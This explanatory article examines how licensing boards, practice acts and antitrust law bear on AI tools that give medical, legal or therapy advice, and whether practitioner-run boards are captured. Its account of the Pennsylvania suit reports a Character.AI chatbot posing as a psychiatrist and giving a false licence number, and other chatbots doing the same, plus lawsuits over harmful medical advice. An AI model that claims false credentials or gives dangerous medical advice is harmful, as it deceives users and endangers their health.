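# Regulatory capture when licensed professionals police competing AI tools

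## How does an AI tool come under the rules of a licensed profession?

In the United States, physicians, psychologists and lawyers need a licence, and each state issues its own. States also license workers outside the older professions, such as barbers, estate agents and court reporters. *Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth, 2017) put the licensed share of American workers at almost 30 percent, but more recent estimates are closer to a fifth or a quarter.

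State licensing boards do most of the work of regulating licensed professions. They admit people to an occupation, discipline them and act against those who practise without a licence, and most of their members usually practise the occupation themselves. For a long time, the unlicensed practitioners they acted against were people. Now computer programs draft contracts, suggest diagnoses and hold conversations that resemble therapy, and boards, courts and state legislatures are deciding which of these things software may do. Bad advice from such a program can injure someone, and practitioners are often the best placed to recognise it, but they also lose income if a cheap program does their work. This creates a worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry deliberately steers its own regulation toward its interests and away from the public's. Antitrust law is also relevant because it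 restricts what competitors may do together to shut out a rival.

### What a licence reserves

Allensworth counts a rule as a licence only if people must meet schooling, experience or examination requirements before they may lawfully do the work. Certification and title rules are weaker because they let anyone do the work. Certification restricts only who may claim to be certified, and a title rule restricts only the use of a word, such as "accountant". Under a title rule, an AI tool may do everything an accountant does as long as nobody markets it as one. Where the state requires a licence, renaming the tool does not help, because the law restricts the work itself.

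A licensed profession's scope of practice is the list of tasks that the law reserves to licence holders. Legislatures write these lists into statutes, usually called practice acts, and often define the tasks with a few broad verbs. The New York State Education Department's *Article 131* defines the practice of medicine as "diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing" for almost any human illness, injury or other ailment. The definition doesn't specify the means, so it covers a diagnosis made with a stethoscope or a questionnaire. Legislatures have good reason to leave the means open, since a list of forbidden techniques would be out of date as soon as somebody thought up a new one. The drafters presumably had human beings in mind, because only people could diagnose anything at the time, but the verbs also apply to software.

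Unauthorized practice is doing a task reserved for licence holders without the required licence, and doing the task well is generally no defence. In a 2025 Marketplace interview, *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise*, Allensworth gave the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for a contract for funeral services. Drafting that contract has always counted as practising law, and an unlicensed human who did it for customers could expect a letter from the bar. With a chatbot, it is much less clear whether the drafting was done by the user who typed the request or by OpenAI, which built the program.

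People can disagree about how broadly to read verbs such as "diagnosing" in a licensing law. A medical textbook that lists the signs of depression doesn't diagnose anyone. A chatbot that responds to a user's description of his symptoms comes much closer to "diagnosing", and one that also names a drug and a dose comes closer still.

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies under an old practice act. The company's platform, Character.AI, lets users build and talk to chatbots with invented personalities. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He typed that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot brought up depression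 and offered an assessment. When he asked whether the assessment could determine if medication would help, it replied that this was within a doctor's remit. When questioned further, it claimed to be registered in Britain and licensed in Pennsylvania, and gave a licence number, PS306189, that is not valid for practising medicine in the state. By mid-April users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

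The central allegation is narrower than the statute would allow. It is that the company practises medicine unlawfully by letting a character that passes for a licensed doctor talk with the public, so it rests more on the false credential than on the remarks about depression. Such credentials are easy to get from chatbots. In *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, White (2026) described how the news organisation Spotlight PA tested ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. The reporter chose a doctor character, or wrote one where the site offered none, and then questioned it. Chatbots on five sites gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers.

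It is harder to decide whether licensing rules cover a chatbot that doesn't pose as a doctor but still tells users what to do about an illness. Private plaintiffs have sued over this kind of advice. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports on a suit that accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers another, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine when it designed a schedule for tapering the drug that kept her alive. If courts accepted these allegations, the activities reserved for licensed professionals would include much of what people ask general-purpose chatbots to do every day.

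The Pennsylvania suit required no new law. One commentator told the trade publication TechTarget that if it succeeds, other states could use their own decades-old practice acts against chatbots, in medicine and in other licensed professions. The commentator expected Character.AI to invoke Section 230, the federal statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, so a ruling on either point is now less likely.

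### Who makes the rules and who sits on the boards

The legislature passes the practice act, which fixes the scope of practice and the conditions for a licence. The legislature also creates the board, often in a separate statute that sets the number of seats and who qualifies for them. The board interprets the act from day to day, and because the act's verbs are general, much depends on how the board reads them.

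A licensing board may sit under a state agency, whose authority over it varies. In Pennsylvania, the Department of State supplied the investigator, and a task force under it had been looking since February for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. According to *The Case Against State Occupational Licensing Boards* (Slivinski, 2025), Michigan houses its boards in an agency designed to oversee them, and Tennessee leaves enforcement for some occupations to the executive branch.

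Most of this does not apply to lawyers. In most states the supreme court, rather than the legislature, has final authority over who may practise law and what counts as practising it. The court commonly delegates the daily work of regulation to a state bar or to committees of lawyers.

Professional associations, such as state medical societies, are private membership groups that represent practitioners and have no state power of their own. They lobby legislatures, comment on proposed rules, and often help choose the members of the licensing board.

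The law firm Cooley (2026) pointed out that the Pennsylvania complaint also raises questions for the Food and Drug Administration, the federal agency that regulates medical devices, including some software. Broadly, the agency judges whether a product is safe and effective and the states judge who may practise, so a tool could satisfy one and still break the other's rules. Payne (2026), in *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight*, took the recent state actions as a sign that federal oversight is falling behind the technology.

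Formally, the governor usually appoints board members and the legislature confirms them. But Slivinski writes that many statutes require the governor to choose from a professional association's list, sometimes of only three or four names, and that in other cases the licensees elect candidates whom the governor must then appoint. Slivinski examined 17 licensed professions across the fifty states and found 23 states in which a trade association effectively controls nominations to at least one board. A state needs only one such board to be counted, and the paper comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and argues for abolishing the boards in their present form. Even so, the practice is clearly not confined to a few states.

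The best evidence on who sits on licensing boards is still Allensworth's survey of the state statutes that create them. She found 1,790 boards and recorded whom the law requires on each. The statutes require a majority of currently licensed practitioners on 1,515 boards, or 85 percent. Where a board issues several licences, for instance to dentists and to dental hygienists, that figure counts all the licensees together. The statutes require a majority from a single type of licensee on 1,239 boards, or 69 percent.

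Practitioners have more control over licensing boards than the allocation of seats suggests, because public seats are not always filled and public members do not always vote. Allensworth also read the minutes of more than eighty boards and found that public seats were often empty, some of them for years, and that public members missed meetings. New Jersey's board for court reporters had a professional majority for every decision it had made since 2014, although by statute it should not have one. The lay member of South Carolina's dental board may not vote on licensing examinations. Allensworth chose these boards selectively, so the minutes don't show how common these problems are.

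Her total also leaves out state bars, which regulate lawyers, because state statutes did not create them. People often quote the figure as if it covered every profession. The survey is nearly ten years old, but dental boards, at least, have not changed much since. Slivinski found that no state had reduced dentists' control of its board after 2015, and that three had added seats for people with a conflict of interest.

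### What a board can do to a tool

Rule-making is a licensing board's broadest power. About 78 percent of the boards in Allensworth's survey have explicit statutory authority to make rules, and some of those rules have the force of law without further action by another body. A board with that authority can declare that a particular use of software counts as practicing the profession, or set conditions on that use, without going back to the legislature.

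A licensing board has the most power over its own licensees, whom it can discipline by reprimanding them or by suspending or revoking their licences. It cannot discipline a software company, so it must use its powers against unlicensed practice instead.

The cheapest of these is the cease-and-desist letter, in which the board tells someone to stop and threatens consequences. The letter often isn't binding until a court or a formal hearing backs it, but a small company may give in anyway, or lose its chance in the market while it argues. In the Marketplace interview, Allensworth recalled a Tennessee programmer who sold schools and hospitals a system that recognised the faces of people barred from the premises. The state's board for alarm installers decided that this was close enough to installing an alarm, so he needed a licence. By his account, getting one would have taken months, and his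 competitors caught up in that time.

If a letter fails, the board can ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop that carries penalties for disobedience. Pennsylvania chose this route, and its practice act makes this easy by letting the medical board petition the court without showing that the conduct injured anyone. In its announcement, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania asked for an order that would stop the conduct immediately. The state therefore has to prove only that someone practised, or offered to practise, without a licence. It does not have to prove that the chatbot's advice was bad, which would have been slow and expensive.

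Criminal prosecution is the last resort. Unauthorized practice can be a crime, but boards generally refer cases to a prosecutor instead of bringing charges themselves. Some boards depend on the state attorney general's office even for their investigations.

### Four ways a rule can bear on an AI tool

A rule may reserve the task to humans. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as states that have done this for therapy. The tool's maker loses the whole market for that use in that state. A person excluded by such a rule can study for a licence, but a program cannot, because only an individual person can hold one. The maker can withdraw, fight the rule, or redescribe the product as something other than therapy and hope the regulator agrees.

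A rule may also require a licensee to sign off on each output. For example, a lawyer may have to read and approve every contract a program drafts before the customer receives it. The tool stays on sale, but each contract costs more to produce. If a draft costs ten cents of computing and a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs ten minutes to check it, the maker's cost per contract rises from ten cents to about fifty dollars. The number of contracts the maker can sell also depends on how many lawyers it can hire. A careful check may be worth the fifty dollars if it catches errors that would cost the customer more. For a simple document, it may only bring the price back to its old level.

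A title rule forbids an AI tool to present itself as a licensed professional, for example by calling itself a psychologist or giving a licence number. This is usually the easiest kind of rule to comply with, because it requires only changes to wording and filters and leaves the tool free to do the profession's work. Compliance is harder for a platform like Character.AI, where users have created more than eighteen million characters and the company would have to police what all of them claim to be.

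Finally, a board can discipline licensees who work with the tool, for example by suspending a physician who lets a program issue prescriptions under her signature. One well-publicised case could be enough to stop doctors from buying the product, supervising it or advising on its design, because they would not risk their licences. The maker may never receive an order that it could challenge in court.

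The rules differ in how much they cost the maker and in what they do for practitioners. A rule that reserves a task for practitioners keeps out substitutes altogether, and one that requires their sign-off brings them paid work. Practitioners can also gain when a board leaves a program alone, as a physician does if she wants it to write up her notes. But when the program offers patients or clients the same service at a lower price, the practitioners on a board are voting on whether a competitor may enter their market. They have money at stake whether or not they think about it, and whether or not the rule is a good one.

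## Why would a board of practitioners favour its own profession, and how often does it?

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Economists had long assumed that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it. Critics at the time often accused the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that regulated railways and trucking, of favouring the railways. Stigler thought that favouring them was the commission's ordinary business.

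George Stigler's argument starts from the state's power to coerce people, which firms lack. An industry with political influence can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new entrants, hold back substitutes or fix prices. Subsidies attract new firms that share them, so he predicted that every industry or occupation with enough influence would seek control over entry. A licence provides that control, since practising without one is an offence. His examples of holding back substitutes were butter producers, who want to suppress margarine, and building unions, which had used building codes to resist labour-saving materials. A program that drafts contracts threatens lawyers in much the same way.

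Stigler's best evidence came from state limits on trucks. By the early 1930s, trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways, and every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the 48 states, the limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railway hauls were long, since trucks were little threat to the railways over long distances. They were also looser where the roads were better, as one would expect if legislatures simply wanted to protect their roads. Together these factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

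Stigler's data on licensing were much weaker. He asked whether eleven occupations, from barbers to lawyers, were licensed earlier in states where they were more numerous or more concentrated in large cities. More than half of the estimates were statistically insignificant, and he conceded the results were "not robust". A reassessment in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition and politics, lists overclaiming as the article's most notable weakness. The article has become shorthand for the idea of regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in it.

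### Who comes to the hearing

The part of the theory that has lasted best explains why nobody objects. If a policy costs each person outside a group only a little, learning about it isn't worth their time, let alone fighting it. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from the political economist Mancur Olson the idea that a small group of producers can organise more easily than its scattered customers.

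Suppose a state has 5,000 practitioners of some profession and 4 million clients, and the profession's board announces a public hearing on banning a new AI tool. The tool diverts $40 million a year in fees from practitioners, or $8,000 each. It saves clients $60 million a year, or $15 each, counting both lower prices and the time they no longer spend on appointments. A ban would therefore cost clients $20 million a year more than it would bring practitioners, but each practitioner has far more at stake than each client.

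Suppose testifying costs $400 in travel and lost work. A client would need almost 27 years of savings to earn that back, so she stays at home even if she is certain that her testimony would decide the matter. A practitioner would earn it back within three weeks of a ban. She may still hope that her colleagues will go instead, but her professional association can get around this by collecting $100 from each practitioner, which gives it $500,000 for a lobbyist, a lawyer and an expert witness. The clients could match that sum with 12.5 cents each, but nobody is in a position to collect it, and collecting it would cost more than it raised.

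The board will then hear from dozens of practitioners, many describing real mistakes the tool has made, and from hardly any clients. Its members can be honest and still get a one-sided picture. The tool's maker will probably appear too, but it wants permission for its own product rather than cheap services in general, and a start-up may decide that one small state isn't worth the fight. A large AI company is a stronger opponent and might even capture a regulator itself.

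Customers sometimes oppose licensing when they are few and organised. Veterinarians were the only occupation in Stigler's sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and states with many livestock relative to their rural population were slower to license them. Hospitals and insurers, which buy medical software in bulk, could similarly oppose restrictions on some AI tools, but people who ask a chatbot about a rash have no such organisation.

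### Why professions rarely get everything they want

If producers always won, regulators would let them charge monopoly prices. Sam Peltzman, who taught with Stigler at Chicago, explained in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) why they usually don't. Suppose a regulator wants as much political support as possible. Call this support M. It falls when the price p goes up, because clients resent paying more, and it rises with the producers' profit π. The regulator will raise the price until the support it loses from clients equals the support it gains from producers:

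M_π × (dπ/dp) = −M_p

Here M_π is the extra support from one more dollar of profit, and M_p, which is negative, is the change in support from one more dollar on the price. The right-hand side is therefore positive, so dπ/dp is positive too, and producers would still gain from a price higher than the one the regulator picks. A monopolist would raise the price until dπ/dp reached zero, so the regulated price stays below the monopoly price. It usually stays above the competitive price as well, because the first small increase costs each client so little that few of them react.

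The model predicts compromises on AI tools. A legislature that weighed its support in this way might require a licensee to sign off on each output rather than annoy millions of users with a ban. Clients could then still use the tool, while practitioners would keep part of the fee. A moderate rule therefore doesn't show that the profession lacked influence.

Peltzman has since offered a less absolute version of Stigler's thesis. He argues that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still hinder competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). For example, the Food and Drug Administration requires proof that new drugs are safe and effective, and large, established firms can bear the cost of that proof far more easily than small innovators.

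In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a related idea, which he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, profited from the same laws because they shut the legal shops for a day. The Baptists supplied a respectable argument, and a politician could please both groups with one vote. For an AI bill, the family of an injured patient and an association of practitioners may form such a coalition. The association's interest in the bill doesn't make the family wrong. One practitioner can also have both motives, such as a psychologist who worries about her patients and her income.

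### Favouring the profession in good faith

A board can also lean toward its profession without any lobbying. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), the legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. He was writing about financial regulators, who came to see the world as bankers did because they identified with bankers, respected them and moved in the same circles. Regulators may not notice this happening. Members of a practitioner-run board already have their profession's outlook, because they were practitioners before they were regulators. They share the licensees' training and idea of good work, and most still practise alongside their board work.

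Allensworth, the law professor who surveyed the boards' membership, gave an example on Freakonomics Radio. At the first board meeting she attended, in Tennessee, the board returned the licence of a doctor who had traded drugs for sex with eleven of his patients. Nobody on the board knew him or stood to gain from the decision. She resists the word "corruption" because the members, most of them physicians, saw a man who had started out like them and lost his way.

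Fear of blame also pushes boards towards strictness. If a board allows a program that examines photographs of skin and it misses a melanoma, the patient can be identified and will have a lawyer and perhaps a reporter's attention. If the board bars the program, and a patient who couldn't get a dermatologist's appointment for months dies of a melanoma it would have caught, nobody will connect the death with the board. A board that wants to avoid blame will therefore be stricter than one that gave both harms equal weight. This pressure has nothing to do with income, so salaried officials would feel it too, and taking practitioners off the board would not remove it.

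### What would count as proof of capture

These arguments describe motives and pressures, and almost any rule that a profession supports will fit at least one of them. Carpenter and Moss believe this is why observers allege capture far too readily. They compare a motive to a bitter quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder. The quarrel gives the police a suspect, but no jury should convict on it. They also cite the economist Roger Noll's observation that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is virtually certain to find some.

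In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the railways could make use of it. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only that one interested observer expected the commission to adopt the railways' view. Scholars have long complained about the lack of better evidence. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter quote the legal scholar Richard Posner, who wrote in 1974 that research on capture had not been systematic.

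By their own definition, capture occurs when an industry deliberately works to make its regulation serve the industry instead of the public, and succeeds "consistently or repeatedly". Anyone who alleges capture should first define the public interest specifically enough for evidence to refute that account. They should then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry deliberately worked for the change and was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

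The first of these requirements is probably the hardest to meet for a rule against an AI tool, because a critic has to say what a good rule would be, and so has to know how often the tool errs and what its users would do without it. Evidence of intent may turn up in letters, minutes and complaints. For example, when North Carolina's dental board moved against non-dentists who whitened teeth, most of the complaints it had received from dentists were about the rivals' low prices and few were about possible harm, according to vLex's *Regulatory Capture Vitiates State Action Immunity*.

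Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture fits practitioner-run boards awkwardly because it assumes that an industry influences a separate regulator. When practitioners are the regulator, the action is the board's vote, and whether it counts as capture depends on what the members intended. Carpenter and Moss require intent even in cases of cultural capture. If the members sincerely believed that a harmless tool was dangerous, the resulting rule would not be capture under this definition, though it would harm clients just as much.

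Carpenter and Moss also doubt that cultural capture often produces barriers to entry. They think firms can more easily agree on a message of deregulation, which helps them all, than on barriers that favour some of them over others. This argument is reasonable for banks but seems weaker for a licensed profession, because a rule against outsiders benefits nearly every licensee and the profession already has an association that can ask for it.

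Capture can be weak or strong. Under weak capture, special interests reduce a regulation's benefits, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new one. A sign-off rule that catches dangerous errors but also raises practitioners' incomes would be weakly captured at most, and the sensible response would be to amend it.

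Nobody has counted how often licensing boards meet this test, and few researchers have looked for proof that boards are captured. The case studies in Carpenter and Moss's book, mostly of American federal agencies, found influence that was real but limited. Those agencies employ full-time officials, whereas practitioners hold most of the seats on the great majority of licensing boards. The motive to favour the profession is therefore much more common among boards than among the agencies in the book.

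### The case for letting practitioners decide

The main economic defence of licensing begins with customers who cannot judge what they are buying. George Akerlof described the problem in 1970 with the example of used cars, and it applies to services in the same way. Suppose half the therapists in a town are good and half are bad, and a session is worth $200 to a client with a good one and $50 with a bad one. Clients can't tell them apart, so they will pay no more than the average, $125. A good therapist who could earn $150 elsewhere leaves. Clients then realise that only bad therapists remain and offer only $50. Good therapists and their clients would all have been happy with a price of $175, but clients won't offer it when they can't tell which therapists are good.

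Hayne Leland showed in 1979 that a minimum quality standard can improve a market where buyers cannot judge quality, because it keeps out the worst sellers. He also warned that a profession left to set its own standard may set it too high.

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, add two reasons that apply to some occupations. Bad work can injure people who never hired the worker, as when part of a building falls on a passer-by. Customers may also underrate training and hire a handyman for a job that needs an electrician. Both problems also arise in medicine and law. A patient who takes antibiotics she didn't need helps breed resistant bacteria that infect others. A man who writes his own will with a chatbot may never learn that it was invalid, because the defect comes to light only after he dies.

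In such cases other practitioners are often the only people who can spot bad work. Allensworth, a severe critic of the boards, accepts this. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn’t Work* summarises her view that licensing makes sense when a job is dangerous and takes professional judgement. She told Freakonomics Radio that a rule can require childcare workers to put babies to sleep on their backs, but no rule can specify how to diagnose cancer. Software complicates the distinction because a regulator can test a diagnostic program on thousands of past cases before anyone buys it, but still needs doctors to say which answers were right.

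Allensworth told Marketplace that board members are experts in their work but not in the consequences of regulating it. A lawyer can see at once that a program has drafted a poor lease, but she knows no better than anyone else how many tenants would have signed with no advice without the program.

### What licensing has done to prices and safety

Kleiner and Soltas tried to weigh the costs of licensing against its benefits by comparing states that license different occupations. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants and Wisconsin does not. They treated such differences as arbitrary and used federal survey data from 2015 onward, which record whether each worker holds a licence. For each occupation in each state, they compared the licensed share of workers with the share they would expect given the occupation and the state. They estimated that moving an occupation from entirely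 unlicensed to entirely licensed raised wages by 15 percent and cut employment by 29 percent.

They also found that customers valued the licensed workers more highly, but this offset only 80 percent of the rise in prices. Higher wages made up for about 60 percent of the cost of the required training. Overall, licensing an occupation destroyed about 12 percent of the value that its services created, and workers bore 70 percent of the loss. Workers already in the occupation can still have reason to lobby for licensing, because a new law often exempts them from the training and the cost falls on those who enter later.

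These figures come from occupations that some states license and others don't. Kleiner and Soltas state that their main results don't cover physicians and lawyers, whom every state licenses. When they extended the pattern in their data to universally licensed occupations, they estimated that licensing raised what customers were willing to pay by 50 percent, enough to make it beneficial on balance. That estimate extrapolates beyond the range of the data, but it still contradicts using the 12 percent loss as an argument against medical licensing.

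Online reviews give customers another way to judge quality. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied transactions on a large platform for hiring home-improvement professionals. Customers responded more to a professional's reviews than to whether the platform had verified a licence. States with stricter licensing requirements had less competition and higher prices, yet customers there were no more satisfied. However, satisfaction reflects only what customers can see, and a homeowner who notices uneven paint will probably miss faulty wiring that causes a fire years later.

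Evidence from medicine is closer to the AI disputes because it concerns a cheaper substitute for physicians. Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and treat many common illnesses, and states differ in how much they may do without a doctor. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier, Park and Wing, 2016) used insurance claims to study the effects of these differences. Stricter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3 to 16 percent. Where only physicians could prescribe controlled drugs, nurse practitioners earned less and physicians earned more. The paper found no sign in infant mortality or malpractice premiums that stricter rules made care safer, but these are coarse measures, and a modest difference in the quality of check-ups might not affect either.

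The best evidence that licensing saves lives comes from childbirth. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) covers the years from 1900 to 1940, when 22 states and at least a dozen cities began to require midwives to hold a licence. Most women gave birth at home with one attendant, so it is easier to link a death to the person in charge than it would be in a modern hospital. Most states had no earlier rules for midwives, so the researchers could observe the start of licensing rather than a small change to it.

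Maternal mortality fell by 7 to 8 percent after a state introduced licences. Anderson and colleagues tested whether general improvements in hygiene could explain the fall by looking at deaths from tetanus and from blood poisoning unrelated to childbirth. Better hygiene should have reduced those deaths too, but they had no such relationship with the licensing laws.

Self-interest shaped the politics behind the midwife licensing laws. Physicians blamed midwives for childbed fever, which caused nearly half of maternal deaths, and many wanted to abolish midwifery. Yet several studies from the time found that mothers died more often under a doctor's care than under a trained midwife's, partly because doctors carried infections from their other patients and used forceps too freely. Many midwives were black or foreign-born and had little political influence. Some physicians accepted licensing only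 because they thought abolition impractical. In California, Washington and Wisconsin, midwives had to pass an examination run by the state's board of medical examiners.

The episode fits Yandle's coalition closely, and the law still saved mothers' lives. It did so by setting conditions under which midwives could go on working. Abolishing midwifery, as many doctors preferred, might not have done the same, and the mortality figures of the time suggest that it could have done harm if it had sent more women to doctors.

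### Four years of board meetings

These studies measure the effects of licensing laws but don't show how boards reach their decisions. For *The Licensing Racket* (2025), Allensworth spent four years observing Tennessee's licensing boards. According to Vanderbilt Law School, her research included hundreds of hours of meetings and interviews with more than 180 people across 28 professions. She found that boards were strict with outsiders and lenient with their own licensees.

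The board for alarm installers was ten times as likely to act on a complaint about unlicensed work as on one about quality or safety. Part of the gap may be innocent, since it is much easier to prove that someone has no licence than that he did a bad job. Licensing requirements also tended to rise. Tennessee created a licence for alcohol and drug counsellors that was meant to be easy to get, so that more people could find treatment. Allensworth said in the Freakonomics Radio interview that it now requires more hours of supervised practice than a physician needs.

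The medical board put a doctor named Michael LaPaglia on probation for dealing in prescription drugs, and he began dealing in another drug while on probation. The board gave him his licence back under much the same restrictions. It revoked the licence only after a federal court had sentenced him to 18 months in prison and Allensworth had written about him in a national magazine.

Cost helps to explain why boards favour their own profession. Licence fees pay for the boards' investigators, and the doctors on a board have reason to keep those fees low for their colleagues. *The Fallen Professional* (2026), a book excerpt in The Practice, reports that only three boards pay the extra two dollars per licensee for alerts about new entries in a national database of disciplinary records.

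Lenient discipline weakens the argument from Akerlof, because a licence is supposed to guarantee that even the poorest client gets a competent practitioner. Hospitals and insurers check disciplinary records, so doctors who have been disciplined tend to end up with employers who have less choice. Allensworth told Freakonomics Radio that 80 percent of physicians who work in Louisiana's prisons have a record of major discipline. Physicians in Tennessee said that any doctor was better than none when the question was whether a bad doctor should keep his licence, but they insisted that patients deserved the best possible care when nurse practitioners sought to work more independently.

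The contrast also helps to separate two explanations that are hard to tell apart from the rules for outsiders alone. A board that mainly feared blame should be as strict with a dangerous doctor as with an untried rival, since it could be blamed for either, while a board that shared the profession's outlook would be strict only with the rival. The Tennessee pattern looks more like the second, although the LaPaglia case suggests that blame can be an effective motive once the public is watching.

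The book's evidence comes mostly from one state and one observer, although Allensworth has made some comparisons with regulators that practitioners don't dominate. She told Freakonomics Radio that she and a colleague had compared about five years of disciplinary cases from Tennessee with cases from Britain, where physicians do not control the bodies that regulate and discipline doctors. British regulators were much more willing to strike off doctors for overprescribing or for sex with patients, but she called the comparison "apples and oranges" because Britain also has a national health service. She also finds the rules for burial services, where an official makes the decisions, much more reasonable than those for funeral directors, who dominate their own board. Neither comparison measures how much of the strictness toward outsiders would disappear if practitioners did not control the boards.

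### How far the evidence carries over to software

Allensworth's book describes one dispute over an AI tool, a face-recognition system that Tennessee's alarm board treated as unlicensed work, but a single case can't show how boards treat such tools in general. The statistical studies did not involve AI, and some of their findings depend on conditions that apply only to people. For example, the losses that Kleiner and Soltas measured come largely from the years workers must spend in training. A rule that bars an AI tool requires no such training, but it removes the cheap substitute entirely, so the resulting loss could be larger or smaller than the 12 percent figure.

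Reviews are also likely to work less well for AI advice than for home improvements. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a mole is dangerous can rate how clear and polite the answer was, but usually not whether it was correct. The older argument for expert oversight is therefore stronger for AI advice than for painters.

The nurse practitioner study is the closest parallel, since a rule that a physician must supervise a nurse resembles a rule that a physician must approve a program's output. It gives some reason to expect that such rules will raise prices and that any gain in safety may be hard to detect. But nurse practitioners are trained, licensed professionals. A new diagnostic program may be better than they are at some tasks and dangerously worse at others, and a board cannot learn which from a study of nurses.

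The midwifery laws give the best reason to think that conditions on a risky new service can do good even when its competitors ask for them. But the gain depended on how many women were dying beforehand, and the laws don't show how dangerous AI tools are. For a particular program, someone has to measure how often the current version errs and compare that with the care its users would otherwise have received, which for many of them is none. Both a board trying to justify a restriction and a critic trying to prove capture need those figures.

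## Can a profession defend a restriction on rivals by saying that it protects the public?

If a professional association measured a program's errors and found that its users would otherwise receive better care, it would have a good argument for restricting the program. Under American antitrust law, it could still lose in court if it imposed the restriction on its own. Judges in these cases consider how a restriction affects competition and leave it to legislatures to decide whether it is good for the public overall.

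Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws "every" contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court said that this section "cannot mean what it says", because every contract restrains somebody. A baker who promises his Monday loaves to one café can't sell them to another. Courts therefore forbid only unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, meaning that they accept no justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs a restraint's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

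If an association of dermatologists persuaded the makers of skin-checking apps to report their error rates in the same format, patients could compare the apps, which is a benefit to competition. If the dermatologists instead agreed to boycott the apps, and this saved lives because the apps were bad, the saved lives would not count as a benefit to competition.

Section 1 also requires an agreement. A dermatologist who decides alone not to work with an app does not violate it, but an association's rule is usually an agreement among competitors. The government can prosecute or seek an injunction, and injured rivals can sue for three times their losses. A licensing board can sometimes claim state-action immunity, but a private association acting on its own authority generally cannot.

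### Doctors against prepaid medicine

In the late 1930s, government employees in Washington set up Group Health Association, a nonprofit that provided medical care for fixed advance payments and paid its doctors salaries. The plan broke the ethical code of the American Medical Association (AMA), whose members mostly charged a fee for each service. The AMA and the local medical society tried to deprive Group Health of doctors, consultations with outside specialists and access to hospitals. The local society expelled one Group Health doctor. When another resigned from Group Health, the committee that had recommended his expulsion asked to withdraw the charges.

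A jury convicted the AMA and the local society of violating section 3 of the Sherman Act, which applies the same prohibition within the District of Columbia. On appeal they argued that they had only regulated the practice of medicine, and that Group Health was an illegal organisation. Judge Miller (1942), in *American Medical Ass'n v. United States*, replied that medical societies "are not law enforcement agencies". He wrote that they could go to court if they thought Group Health was breaking the law, and ask the legislature to change the law if they thought it was too weak.

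Many doctors may believe that a chatbot that diagnoses illnesses is practising medicine without a licence. Under Miller's reasoning, their association may report the chatbot's maker to the licensing board, but it may not organise a boycott based on its own judgment.

The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the convictions in 1943, holding that it made no difference that the defendants were physicians. According to Time, the fines were only $2,500 and $1,500, but Group Health had 3,300 government workers as members, and the ruling helped prepaid care. The justices also quoted, without objection, the trial judge's instruction that reasonable rules to maintain medical standards would be lawful even if they indirectly restrained Group Health, as long as the society had not designed them to do so. A medical association's rule that doctors check every scan report before operating, whether a person or a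 program wrote it, would be easier to defend than a rule that applied only to reports written by programs.

### Fees, bids and public safety

The justices had avoided deciding whether a physician's own practice counted as trade, which left open an exemption for professions. *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975) ruled that out. A couple buying a house in Virginia needed a lawyer to examine the title. They wrote to 36 lawyers, and none of the 19 who replied would charge less than the minimum in the county bar association's fee schedule. The Supreme Court held that the schedule violated section 1. But the justices added in a footnote that it would be unrealistic to treat professions exactly like other businesses, and that a practice that would be illegal in another business might deserve different treatment in a profession.

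The National Society of Professional Engineers relied heavily on that footnote three years later. Its ethical code forbade members to quote a price until the client had chosen an engineer, and required them to withdraw if a client insisted on comparing prices. The society argued that the rule protected public safety, because engineers who had to bid low would skimp on design work and produce inferior and possibly dangerous structures.

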